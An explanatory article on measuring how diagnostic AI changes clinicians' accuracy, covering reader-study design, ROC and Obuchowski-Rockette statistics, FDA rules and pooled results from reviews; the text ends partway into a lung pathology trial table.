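# How AI assistance changes the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses

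## What can happen when a doctor sees an AI's answer

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's images, test results or written history to assess what is wrong. Some products do one narrow job, such as looking for cancer on a mammogram, while general-purpose chatbots can suggest diagnoses for almost any case a doctor types in. A doctor usually makes the final decision, and the rules for some products are written on that assumption. A section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, in the eCFR, describes software that characterises a lesion and leaves the diagnosis and the patient's care to the clinical user.

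An accurate AI therefore does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis. The doctor may accept or reject its answer, and would sometimes have done better without seeing it. To measure the AI's effect, researchers compare how clinicians perform the same diagnostic task when they can see its output (*assisted* reading) and when they can't (*unassisted* reading). The clinician is called the *reader*, even when the case is a written history rather than an image. *AI alone* means the system's own answers, scored with no clinician involved.

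### What the doctor sees, and when

The simplest output is a mark on an image showing where something may be abnormal. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the examples of clusters of tiny calcium deposits on a mammogram and polyps on a CT scan of the colon. The doctor decides what is at the marked spot.

Other software gives a probability that disease is present, or a category such as "suspicious" or "normal", which it usually gets by applying a cut-off to a probability. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave veterinary radiologists an AI tool that estimated the likelihood of 33 findings on X-rays of dogs. The tool displayed a red triangle beside any finding it rated at 60% or higher, so a finding at 61% got a triangle and one at 59% did not, even though the two estimates were almost the same.

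*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023) reports that AI systems for chest X-rays usually display a confidence score and mark where the abnormality lies, either with an outline or with a heatmap, which colours part of the image. The heatmap in the retinal system described in *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Retinal Disease* (2023) instead colours the regions that most influenced the model's classification, which may not be where the disease is. A doctor who mistakes this kind of heatmap for one that marks the abnormality may look for a lesion in the wrong place.

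A chatbot gives the doctor a diagnosis or a ranked list of candidates, often with a paragraph of reasoning. The answer depends on what the doctor chooses to type in, and it may not include a probability. It can also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, argues that users easily overlook confabulations because people tend to defer to automated aids.

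AI software also varies in when it acts, and some acts before any doctor has looked at the scan. Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue, and under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, it reports nothing else from its analysis of the image. In breast screening, an AI score can also determine how many radiologists read a mammogram, one of the arrangements that Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

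A doctor can see the AI's output throughout their own reading, which the FDA calls concurrent reading, or see it only after finishing a normal interpretation, with the chance to revise. Fogliato and colleagues compared these two arrangements, calling them one-step and two-step workflows. The output can also come later. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the GEMINI study, in which radiologists decided on each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recalling the woman but the AI's output favored recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the AI's regions of interest on the screen.

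The order also affects what researchers can measure. A two-step workflow records the doctor's answer before the AI's answer appears, so researchers can see in each case whether the doctor's answer changed. With a one-step workflow, they have to get the doctor's independent answer another way, such as from a separate session without AI.

### How to score an answer

Judging whether a reader or an AI is right requires a *reference standard* to check the answer against. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. For a breast lump, it might be a biopsy. For a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, where no one would take tissue, it might be an expert panel's verdict. Panels make mistakes, and when one does, a reader who was right is marked wrong.

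*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the doctor or the AI classifies as positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom they classify as negative. For example, if a doctor sees 50 patients with pneumonia and 50 without, and classifies 45 of the first group as positive and 40 of the second as negative, the doctor's sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 80%.

There is a trade-off between these two numbers. An AI that gives probabilities can catch more disease with a lower cut-off, but it will also raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off, and the area under it, the *AUC*, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if an AI gives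 two diseased patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients 0.6 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. Readers can have an AUC too, if they rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering only yes or no.

AUC measures only how well an AI's scores rank patients, so an AI with a high AUC can still show doctors inaccurate flags if its cut-off is badly placed.

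*Prevalence* is the share of cases in which the disease is present, and it affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* (2020) gives the example of a test with the same 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the pneumonia reader. When half the patients are ill, 82% of positive results are correct, but this falls to 19% when only 5% are ill, because false alarms among the many healthy patients outnumber the correct positives. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence of cancer in European breast screening programmes at 0.5%, or 50 women in 10,000. The same test would find 45 of those cancers and raise 1,990 false alarms.

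When few of the people tested have the disease, the percentage of correct answers is also misleading on its own. A reader who called all 10,000 of those mammograms normal would be right 99.5% of the time but would find no cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity do not mathematically depend on prevalence, but in practice they can change too. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both vary with how patients present and what tests they have already had. Researchers also often include a high proportion of cases with disease so that they need fewer cases overall, and the FDA cautions in its guidance that readers who notice this may change the way they read.

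### Four combinations of right and wrong

Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the doctor's unassisted diagnosis and the AI's answer are each right or wrong when judged against a reference standard.

An AI's answer can change whether the doctor's diagnosis is correct when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If both are right, the AI's answer can only reassure the doctor, and if both are wrong, neither can supply the correct diagnosis.

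When a doctor is wrong and the AI is right, the doctor may switch to the right answer, which is a *correction*, or keep the wrong one, which is a missed correction. Each missed correction may be an example of *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct AI output or giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants.

When a doctor is right and the AI is wrong, seeing the AI's answer can make the diagnosis worse. If the doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's incorrect output, the mistake is called an *induced error*. The doctor may also keep the original answer, in which case the diagnosis stays correct.

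*Automation bias* is broader than induced error. It means following incorrect AI output when the clinician's own judgement, or the evidence in view, would have led to the right answer, whether or not the clinician had already committed to an answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite contradictory clinical information. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a visible nodule that the software did not mark.

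Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, add the final decision, which turns four groups into eight patterns. They list the bias that would make each pattern more likely, such as automation bias for the induced error and "self-anchoring bias" for the missed correction. But the patterns are only counts of right and wrong answers, so a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis out of deference to the AI would look the same in the data as one who was persuaded by its reasonable but mistaken argument.

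*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers can't infer whether the person relied on the AI. A radiologist who agrees with a correct AI may have studied the scan carefully or barely glanced at it.

### An illustration with 100 cases

The numbers below are from an invented example in which one doctor and one AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The doctor accepts the AI's advice in half of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 4 of the 10 where only the doctor's own answer is right.

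| Reader unassisted | AI alone | Cases | What happens in assisted reading | Right answers, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | No change | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 7.5 corrections, 7.5 missed corrections | 7.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 induced errors, 6 right answers kept | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | No change | 0 |
| **Score: 80** | **Score: 85** | **100** | | **83.5** |

(The half case is an average, as if the reader had worked through many such sets.)

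Unassisted, the reader gets 70 + 10 = 80 cases right, and the AI alone gets 70 + 15 = 85. With assistance, the reader corrects 7.5 errors but makes 4 induced errors, so the assisted score is 80 + 7.5 − 4 = 83.5. The *treatment effect* of the AI on this reader is the difference between the assisted and unassisted scores, here a gain of 3.5 cases in 100.

The doctor is more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that took the AI's answer every time would have scored 85. The assisted doctor scores lower because they turn down 7.5 correct AI answers and resist only 6 AI mistakes. Research on human-AI teams reserves the word *complementarity* for a team that outperforms both of its members, the definition in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), so this pair does not have it.

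In 95 of the 100 cases, the doctor or the AI, or both, had the right answer, so a doctor who always sided with whichever was right would score 95. No real doctor could do this, because it would require knowing who was right every time they disagreed, but 95 is still useful as a ceiling. The 11.5 cases between 83.5 and 95 are the 7.5 missed corrections and the 4 induced errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more realistic benchmark, the score that comes from making the best possible use of the information in both predictions.

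How often the reader follows the AI is a poor guide to how much the AI helps. The reader and the AI disagree in 25 cases, and the reader switches to the AI's answer in 11.5 of them, or 46%. The assisted score would have been 91.5 if the AI had been right in all 11.5, but 71.5, well below the reader's unassisted score, if it had been wrong in 10 of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures disagreements where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches when the AI is right, here 7.5 out of 15 disagreements, or 50%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when the AI is wrong, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.

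The sum depends on an assumption that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement: if the reader and the AI give the same answer, the reader keeps it. Readers sometimes don't, because a second look at the scan can lead them to correct an answer that both had wrong or abandon one that both had right. The assumption covers fewer situations in written cases, where many diagnoses are possible and the doctor and the AI can give different wrong answers. The doctor may then replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which doesn't change the score but may change the treatment.

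All errors also count equally in a single score. Suppose all 7.5 corrections were false alarms that the reader withdrew, and all 4 induced errors were cancers that the reader had spotted but then dismissed on the AI's advice. The total would still rise from 80 to 83.5, even though four more patients would go home with an undiagnosed cancer.

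## How reader studies measure the effect of AI

The doctor in the 100-case example gained 3.5 right answers from the AI. If this were a real experiment on one doctor, it wouldn't show whether another doctor would gain as much, or whether the same doctor would gain as much with the next 100 patients. Researchers therefore have several readers interpret many cases with and without AI, and their analysis accounts for chance variation in which readers and cases are included. This is called a *multi-reader multi-case* (MRMC) study. Statisticians and radiologists developed the standard analyses in the 1990s to compare imaging techniques. Researchers use the same analyses to compare reading with AI and reading without it.

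### Choosing cases and readers

Researchers usually build the case set from stored images and include a far higher share of diseased cases than a clinic would see. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, 17 radiologists read from a set of 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. At the 0.5% prevalence typical of European screening, finding 250 cancers would take about 50,000 mammograms. If all 17 radiologists read each mammogram twice, the study would need 1.7 million readings instead of 17,000.

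The FDA accepts this kind of enrichment, as well as stress testing, which means adding cases that clinicians find unusually hard. It advises against choosing cases by how well the AI performs on them, since a set made up of the AI's successes would guarantee a gain. It also wants the test cases to be independent of those the developers used to build the software.

The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the product. A few colleagues from one clinic may share training and habits, so their results may not apply to other clinicians. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study whose results are meant to apply to readers in general.

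### Arranging the readings

In a *fully crossed* study, every reader interprets every case both with and without AI. A weak reader or a difficult case then lowers accuracy in both conditions, which makes the difference between them easier to detect. Some studies assign each reader to only one condition, which requires more readers and more readings. In one example from Hillis and Schartz, a fully crossed study needs 8 readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. A study with a separate group of readers for each condition needs 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings.

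Crossing has the drawback that each reader reads each case twice. In a *crossover* study, the two readings take place in separate sessions. In one version described by the FDA, researchers randomly split the cases into two halves. Readers read all the cases in both sessions, using AI for one half in the first session and for the other half in the second. If readers are more accurate in one session than in the other, both conditions benefit equally. Such a difference appeared in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), where 51 people read the same knee X-rays in two sessions and were significantly less accurate the second time by one of the study's two scoring standards.

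The gap between sessions, called the *washout period*, gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but many studies have used less. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found 68 in which memory could have affected the result. The median gap was 14 days, and only 19 of the 68 reported a gap of 28 days or more. In 15, every reader saw at least one of the conditions at the same point in the sequence, so any benefit from having seen the cases before would have gone to whichever condition came later.

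It isn't clear how much readers remember. In the research that Haygood and colleagues review, readers recognized images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, tested 33 radiologists without telling them in advance that memory was the subject. After a median of 35 hours, the radiologists recognized half of the patients they had seen before, but also thought they recognized 20% of patients they had never seen. The repeat X-rays were follow-up images of the same patients, and identical images might be easier to recognize. The results suggest that a gap of a day, which six of the 68 experiments in Haygood's review used, is too short.

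Swapping the order cancels the general advantage of seeing a case a second time, but not the effect of remembering the AI's answers. A reader who saw the AI's answer in the first session may remember it in the second, when they are supposed to be working without it. If the AI was usually right, this makes the unassisted score too high and the AI's measured benefit too small. Readers who started without AI have no AI answers to remember, so their results don't offset this error. Researchers can check for the problem by testing whether the AI's apparent effect depends on which session readers used it in. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that it did, although 51 participants may be too few to detect a small carryover effect.

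In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists always worked without AI first and with it six weeks later. The long gap makes memory of the first session less likely to affect the results, but the design can't separate the effect of the AI from that of practice with the task.

The order of cases within a session also matters. Readers may tire, and *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analyzed six enriched studies to look for changes in accuracy and speed as a session went on. One case can also influence the next. *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* found that the eye movements and decisions of seven out of ten radiologists correlated with their behavior on preceding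 cases. Shuffling the cases separately for each reader stops these effects from falling on the same cases every time.

The alternative to a crossover is *sequential* reading, which uses the two-step workflow. The reader answers before and after seeing the AI's output, in a single sitting. Remembering the case isn't a problem, because the reader is supposed to remember it. The reader's mood and alertness are also much the same for both answers, so less random variation obscures the AI's effect. But the second answer comes after extra time with the case, and a second look might have improved the answer without any AI. Readers may also put less effort into the first answer when they know that help is coming. To counter this, the FDA suggests withholding the AI's output for a random fraction of cases and letting readers find out only after they have answered.

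The right study design depends partly on how doctors will use the software. The FDA matches sequential reading to software that doctors consult after making their own interpretation, and the crossover design to software that is on the screen throughout.

### Choosing what to score

The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, such as AUC, for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. To get both, researchers can ask readers to first make a clinical decision on each case, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale, such as 0 to 100.

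The two kinds of measure can give different results. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, published in 2026, reports a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. This can happen if, for example, a radiologist recalls any patient whose suspicion score is above 50, and AI output raises the score for a cancer from 60 to 80. The cancer now ranks above more of the healthy cases and the AUC may rise, but the radiologist would have recalled the patient without AI.

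An AI that makes readers more willing to call any case abnormal will raise sensitivity and lower specificity, perhaps without improving their ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Researchers who could pick the measure after seeing the data could often find one that improved, so the FDA wants the endpoints fixed before the study starts.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

If five readers gain an average of 0.04 in AUC, it may be because they happen to work well with the software or because the cases happen to suit it. Statisticians treat readers as *random* when they want to generalize to the wider population the readers came from, and as *fixed* when the conclusion covers only the readers in the study. They can make the same choice for cases.

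Hillis and Schartz show how many more cases a study needs if its conclusion is to apply beyond the readers and cases it tested. They use data from a study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 114 patients. That study compared two ways of presenting MRI scans without AI, but the same statistical methods apply to studies of AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 with five readers, a new study would need 126 cases if it treated readers as fixed, 166 if it treated cases as fixed, and 213 if it treated both as random.

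A study with fixed readers can still be useful, especially as a first step, but it doesn't justify conclusions about radiologists in general. Hillis and Schartz write that authors too often fail to say which population their results apply to.

Counting the 570 readings in each condition (five readers times 114 cases) as independent would be even worse, because a scan that misleads one radiologist will often mislead the others. Five wrong answers on the same scan therefore provide less evidence than five wrong answers on different scans.

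### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The usual way of handling this overlap is a model that Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995. It starts from each reader's AUC in each condition and splits it into parts:

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- θ̂ᵢⱼ is the AUC estimated for reader *j* in condition *i*, where the condition is with or without AI.
- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition. The difference between the two values of τ is the average effect of the AI, which the study is trying to estimate.
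- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader *j* is than the average reader in both conditions.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ captures how reader *j*'s response to the AI differs from the average response. Its variance is σ²(TR).
- εᵢⱼ is error, which comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is σ²(ε).

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, and the model describes these correlations with three covariances. The last column below gives the estimates from the aortic study.

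| Term | Which two errors it links | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same reader, different conditions | 0.000347 |
| Cov2 | Different readers, same condition | 0.000344 |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different conditions | 0.000239 |

The other two values are 0.000200 for σ²(TR) and 0.000802 for σ²(ε).

Calculating the uncertainty in the AI's average effect starts with a single reader's gain, which is their assisted AUC minus their unassisted AUC. The terms μ and Rⱼ appear in both AUCs and cancel, so the reader's general skill doesn't affect the gain. The variance of the gain is 2[σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1]. Cov1 is subtracted because an unusually hard set of cases lowers both of the reader's AUCs, and taking the difference removes that shared part.

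Next, consider two readers. Their gains are not independent, because the cases may favor one condition for both of them. The covariance between the two gains is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over *r* readers then gives the variance of the estimated effect:

Variance = (2/*r*)[σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (*r* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

For the five readers in the aortic study, the part in square brackets is 0.000200 + 0.000802 − 0.000347 + 4 × 0.000105, or about 0.00108. Multiplying by 2/5 gives 0.00043, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.021. The average AUCs differed by 0.044, roughly twice the standard error. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a large one.

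### When more readers stop helping

As the number of readers *r* grows, the variance shrinks towards 2(Cov2 − Cov3) but never falls below it, because the factor (*r* − 1) grows almost as fast as the 2/*r* in front of the formula shrinks. Adding readers can't remove this remaining uncertainty because it comes from the cases, which are the same for every reader.

Hillis and Schartz assume that σ²(ε) and the three covariances are inversely proportional to the number of cases, while σ²(TR) stays the same. Under this assumption, the aortic values give the following standard errors for the difference in AUC.

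| Readers | 57 cases | 114 cases | 456 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| No limit | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Suppose a team has 5 readers and 57 cases. Recruiting 45 more readers would cut the standard error from 0.028 to 0.021 and require 5,700 readings in total. Doubling the cases instead would achieve the same standard error with 1,140 readings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, the team needs a standard error of about 0.018, which it can't reach with 57 cases, however many readers it recruits.

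Too few readers cause a similar problem. Readers differ in how they respond, so a variance of 2σ²(TR)/*r* would remain even with unlimited cases. A very small group also gives a poor estimate of how much readers differ. Hillis and Schartz calculated that with three readers, even 2,000 cases were not enough.

The shared part of the uncertainty may be larger in studies of AI than in older studies of imaging techniques. If the software misses a tumor, every assisted reader sees the same wrong output on that case, so their errors are likely to become more alike. The unassisted readings have no such output in common. This would tend to increase Cov2 relative to Cov3, and adding readers can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the gap between them. It would also conflict with the model's assumption that errors are equally correlated across readers in both conditions.

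The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods are also common. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method recalculates each reader's AUC with each case left out in turn. Researchers convert the resulting changes, which reflect how much each case contributed, into "pseudovalues" that they compare using a conventional analysis of variance. In a fully crossed study, the two methods are equivalent if the Obuchowski-Rockette method estimates its covariances by the same leave-one-out procedure.

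Brandon Gallas and colleagues developed the U-statistic method, which uses the fact that the AUC is an average over all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. This fact leads to an explicit formula for the variance. The method also makes it easier to plan a study whose ratio of diseased to healthy cases differs from the pilot's, but it works only for AUC and other measures with the same mathematical structure.

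### What the FDA requires

US rules require this kind of evidence before some products can be sold. Makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on certain images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, must show through premarket notification, known as 510(k), that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation for this class also requires test results showing that the software improves readers' performance in the population it is meant for, so high accuracy for the AI alone would not be enough.

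The FDA's guidance on how to show this is not binding. The agency recommends a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, normally comparing assisted with unassisted reading, and a full protocol that justifies the number of readers and cases. It also asks for confidence intervals that reflect variation among both readers and cases, and for results broken down by factors such as lesion size. If a company wants to reuse test cases for a later version of its software, the FDA recommends a "firewall" that keeps the developers from seeing them. The guidance does not cover triage software or software that gives a diagnostic score for a finding.

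In October 2025, the FDA received a petition to exempt some radiology AI from premarket notification. It refused in a letter dated April 1, 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had reviewed every submission it cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results.

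The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a doctor often can't tell whether the output for a particular patient is right. For example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether a flag on a screening mammogram is a false alarm. Testing before sale matters more if users can't reliably spot errors as they work.

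### How the laboratory differs from the clinic

A well-run MRMC study gives a sound estimate of the AI's effect under the conditions of the study, but readers may behave differently in a clinic. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested this by having nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had already interpreted in their own clinical work. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they had also differed less from one another.

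The study had no AI condition, so it can't show whether laboratory conditions exaggerate the benefit of AI. They might, because readers who make more mistakes than usual give the software more to correct. But if those readers are less careful in general, they may also check the software's output less carefully. One possible reason for the gap is that readers know no patient's care depends on their answers in a study. The FDA lists this among the ways such studies can mislead. Knowing that researchers are watching could instead make readers more careful with the AI than they would be in routine practice.

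Reader studies also differ from clinical practice in using enriched case sets, in which disease is more common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes how the prevalence of disease shifts observers' threshold for calling something abnormal. Assisted and unassisted readers in a study face the same prevalence, so the shift would cancel out in a comparison between them if AI had the same effect at every prevalence.

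A reader study with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients could overstate how often doctors will act on a correct AI warning in practice, because positive results are much less reliable when disease is rare. When half the patients in a study have cancer, readers will find that the AI's flags are usually right. In screening, where cancer is much rarer, an AI as accurate as the test in the earlier example would be right in only about 2% of its flags. Radiologists who see one false alarm after another may start to ignore the flags, including the few that are correct.

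Many reader studies also leave out clinical history. A radiologist at work may know that a patient has a fever, had surgery last month, or had the same shadow on a scan five years ago. Image-reading AI often has only the image, so withholding the history removes one of the doctor's advantages over the software and may make the AI look more useful than it would be in practice. The effect will depend on the task, since a fracture may be obvious without any history, but pneumonia and a healing scar can look alike.

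### Who decides the right answer

All of these calculations depend on the reference standard being correct. If it comes from expert opinion, the FDA says the experts should not also be readers in the study. They also should not have seen the AI's output. Suppose the AI misses a faint fracture, and an expert who has seen its output agrees that the bone is normal. A reader who spots the fracture is then marked wrong. If the reader later switches to the AI's answer, the study will count an error caused by the AI as a correction.

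This may become harder to avoid as AI spreads, because researchers often take reference answers from hospital records, and the doctors who wrote those records may have used AI. The software can also affect which patients have a definite answer. If doctors order a biopsy when the AI flags a possible cancer but not when it doesn't, the cancers it missed are less likely to be found.

A related problem arises when the AI has learned from the same set of labels that researchers use to score it. Baltay and colleagues investigated this in a crossover study in which Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. The AI was a small image classifier, a ResNet-18, trained on other X-rays and labels from the same public collection. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the AI would be right on 35 of them according to the collection's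 labels. In the AI condition, students gave an answer, saw the AI's output and then gave a final answer.

AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the collection's own labels, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing the labels or the AI's output. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. When the students' answers on the other 27 were scored against the panel's verdicts, AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the effect was not significant in the main analysis.

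Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's label, rather than from wrong labels on clear images. On the 27 clear images, the gain was small and non-significant with the original labels too. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all diseased, there was again no significant benefit.

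The panel is not clearly the better judge either. Its members often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). So Baltay and colleagues claim only that the result changed between two expert standards, not that they had found the true one. The size of the change may not carry over to doctors, who know more about knees than the teenagers in the study. But the same mechanism could affect any study in which many cases are borderline and the AI was trained on the same conventions used for scoring.

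### What an average hides

The students' final answers also show that an average effect can combine corrected errors with new ones. Under the original labels, seeing the AI's output changed 184 wrong answers to right and 59 right answers to wrong, a net gain of 125 in 2,550 answers, or 4.9 percentage points. The average effect would have been the same with 125 corrections and no induced errors, or with 525 corrections and 400 induced errors, though doctors and patients would have reason to feel very differently about the three results.

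A crossover study that records only one answer per session can't count these changes as directly. Readers sometimes give different answers to the same case even without AI, so the software may not be the reason an answer was right in one session and wrong in the other. Averaging over many cases removes much of this noise, but the average doesn't show which answers the AI changed.

An AI that improves average accuracy can still make some readers less accurate. In the Obuchowski-Rockette model, σ²(TR) measures how much the AI's effect varies between readers. The aortic study's value of 0.000200 implies that readers' true gains have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If an AI improved AUC by 0.02 on average with that much spread, it would make about one reader in six less accurate. The variance doesn't show which readers those are, and researchers who look for them by comparing each reader's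 gain with their unassisted score have to allow for regression to the mean, because readers who scored badly by chance will tend to improve anyway. Hillis and Schartz note that published studies rarely report the model's variance estimates, so the spread of gains usually can't be calculated.

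## Average gains when AI helps doctors read images

Most studies of image-reading AI report an average over all their readers. Four recent reviews pooled these averages, and all four found that readers were more accurate with AI than without it.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) covered cancer diagnosis from chest X-rays, CT and MRI. *Enhanced fracture detection on radiographs with AI assistance for clinicians* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covered fractures on X-rays. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added fractures on CT and MRI. The fourth review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024), drew mostly on studies in which readers judged photographs or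 magnified images of the skin.

| Review | Task | Studies pooled | Sensitivity, unassisted → assisted | Specificity, unassisted → assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Cancer on X-ray, CT and MRI | 23 | 66% → 79% | 82% → 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Fractures on X-ray | 26 | 77% → 87% | 88% → 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fractures on X-ray, CT and MRI | 17 | 73% → 87% | 94% → 95% |
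| Krakowski and colleagues | Skin cancer | 10 | 74.8% → 81.1% | 81.5% → 86.1% |

The figures from Qin and colleagues suggest that, with AI help, a reader would get 10 more X-rays right for every 100 with a fracture and raise 4 fewer false alarms for every 100 without one. They counted an X-ray with fractures as correct only if the reader found every fracture, which is stricter than the usual rule. The AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

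The two fracture reviews share about a dozen studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Much of the software is also old. Krakowski's search for studies ended in 2022 and Zhao's in February 2024.

Results vary a good deal between studies. In one of the 26 studies Qin included, by Hendrix and colleagues, sensitivity for fractures of a small wrist bone fell from 79% to 73% with AI, while specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Agarwal and colleagues found no average gain from AI in an experiment with radiologists.

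### How a 13-point gain can fail to be significant

Zhao and colleagues found that sensitivity rose from 66% without AI assistance to 79% with it, but they called the overall difference between assisted and unassisted readers not statistically significant. They pooled the two sets of results separately, and the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity were 58% to 74% without assistance and 71% to 88% with it. They appear to have based their conclusion on the overlap between these intervals.

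Two confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Here, each sensitivity has a standard error of about 4 points. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 6 points and a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 25 points, which excludes zero. By the same calculation, the 5-point rise in specificity would not be significant.

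The estimates with and without AI aren't independent, though, because in most of the studies the same readers interpreted the same images both ways. In Qin's review of fracture studies, unassisted sensitivity ranged from 54% to 96% across studies, since some had harder fractures or less skilled readers. That spread is unrelated to AI, but it widens the confidence interval around each pooled average. Comparisons within each study were far more consistent, with sensitivity rising in 25 of the 26 studies when readers used AI.

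A better method is to calculate the gain within each study and then average the gains. Qin and colleagues did this and found an average gain in sensitivity of 9.5 points (confidence interval 6.8 to 12.1). Zhang and colleagues found gains of 13 points in sensitivity (10 to 17) and 2 points in specificity (0 to 3). Zhao and colleagues couldn't do the same for cancer because only two of their 34 studies reported a confidence interval for the difference.

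Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the higher sensitivity in the cancer studies, but it could explain the higher specificity. Flaws in the studies could still have inflated both.

### A trial in lung pathology

In pathology, McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) reviewed the accuracy of AI itself in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, but their results don't show how pathologists perform when they use it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how pathologists perform with AI in a randomized crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, a model for lung tissue that Guo's team had built.

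Eight pathologists from one Chinese hospital each read 658 cases with and without the AI's answer, with a four-week washout between sessions. They were randomly assigned to use the AI in the first or second session. The main endpoint was the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Task | Cases | Unassisted | Assisted | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
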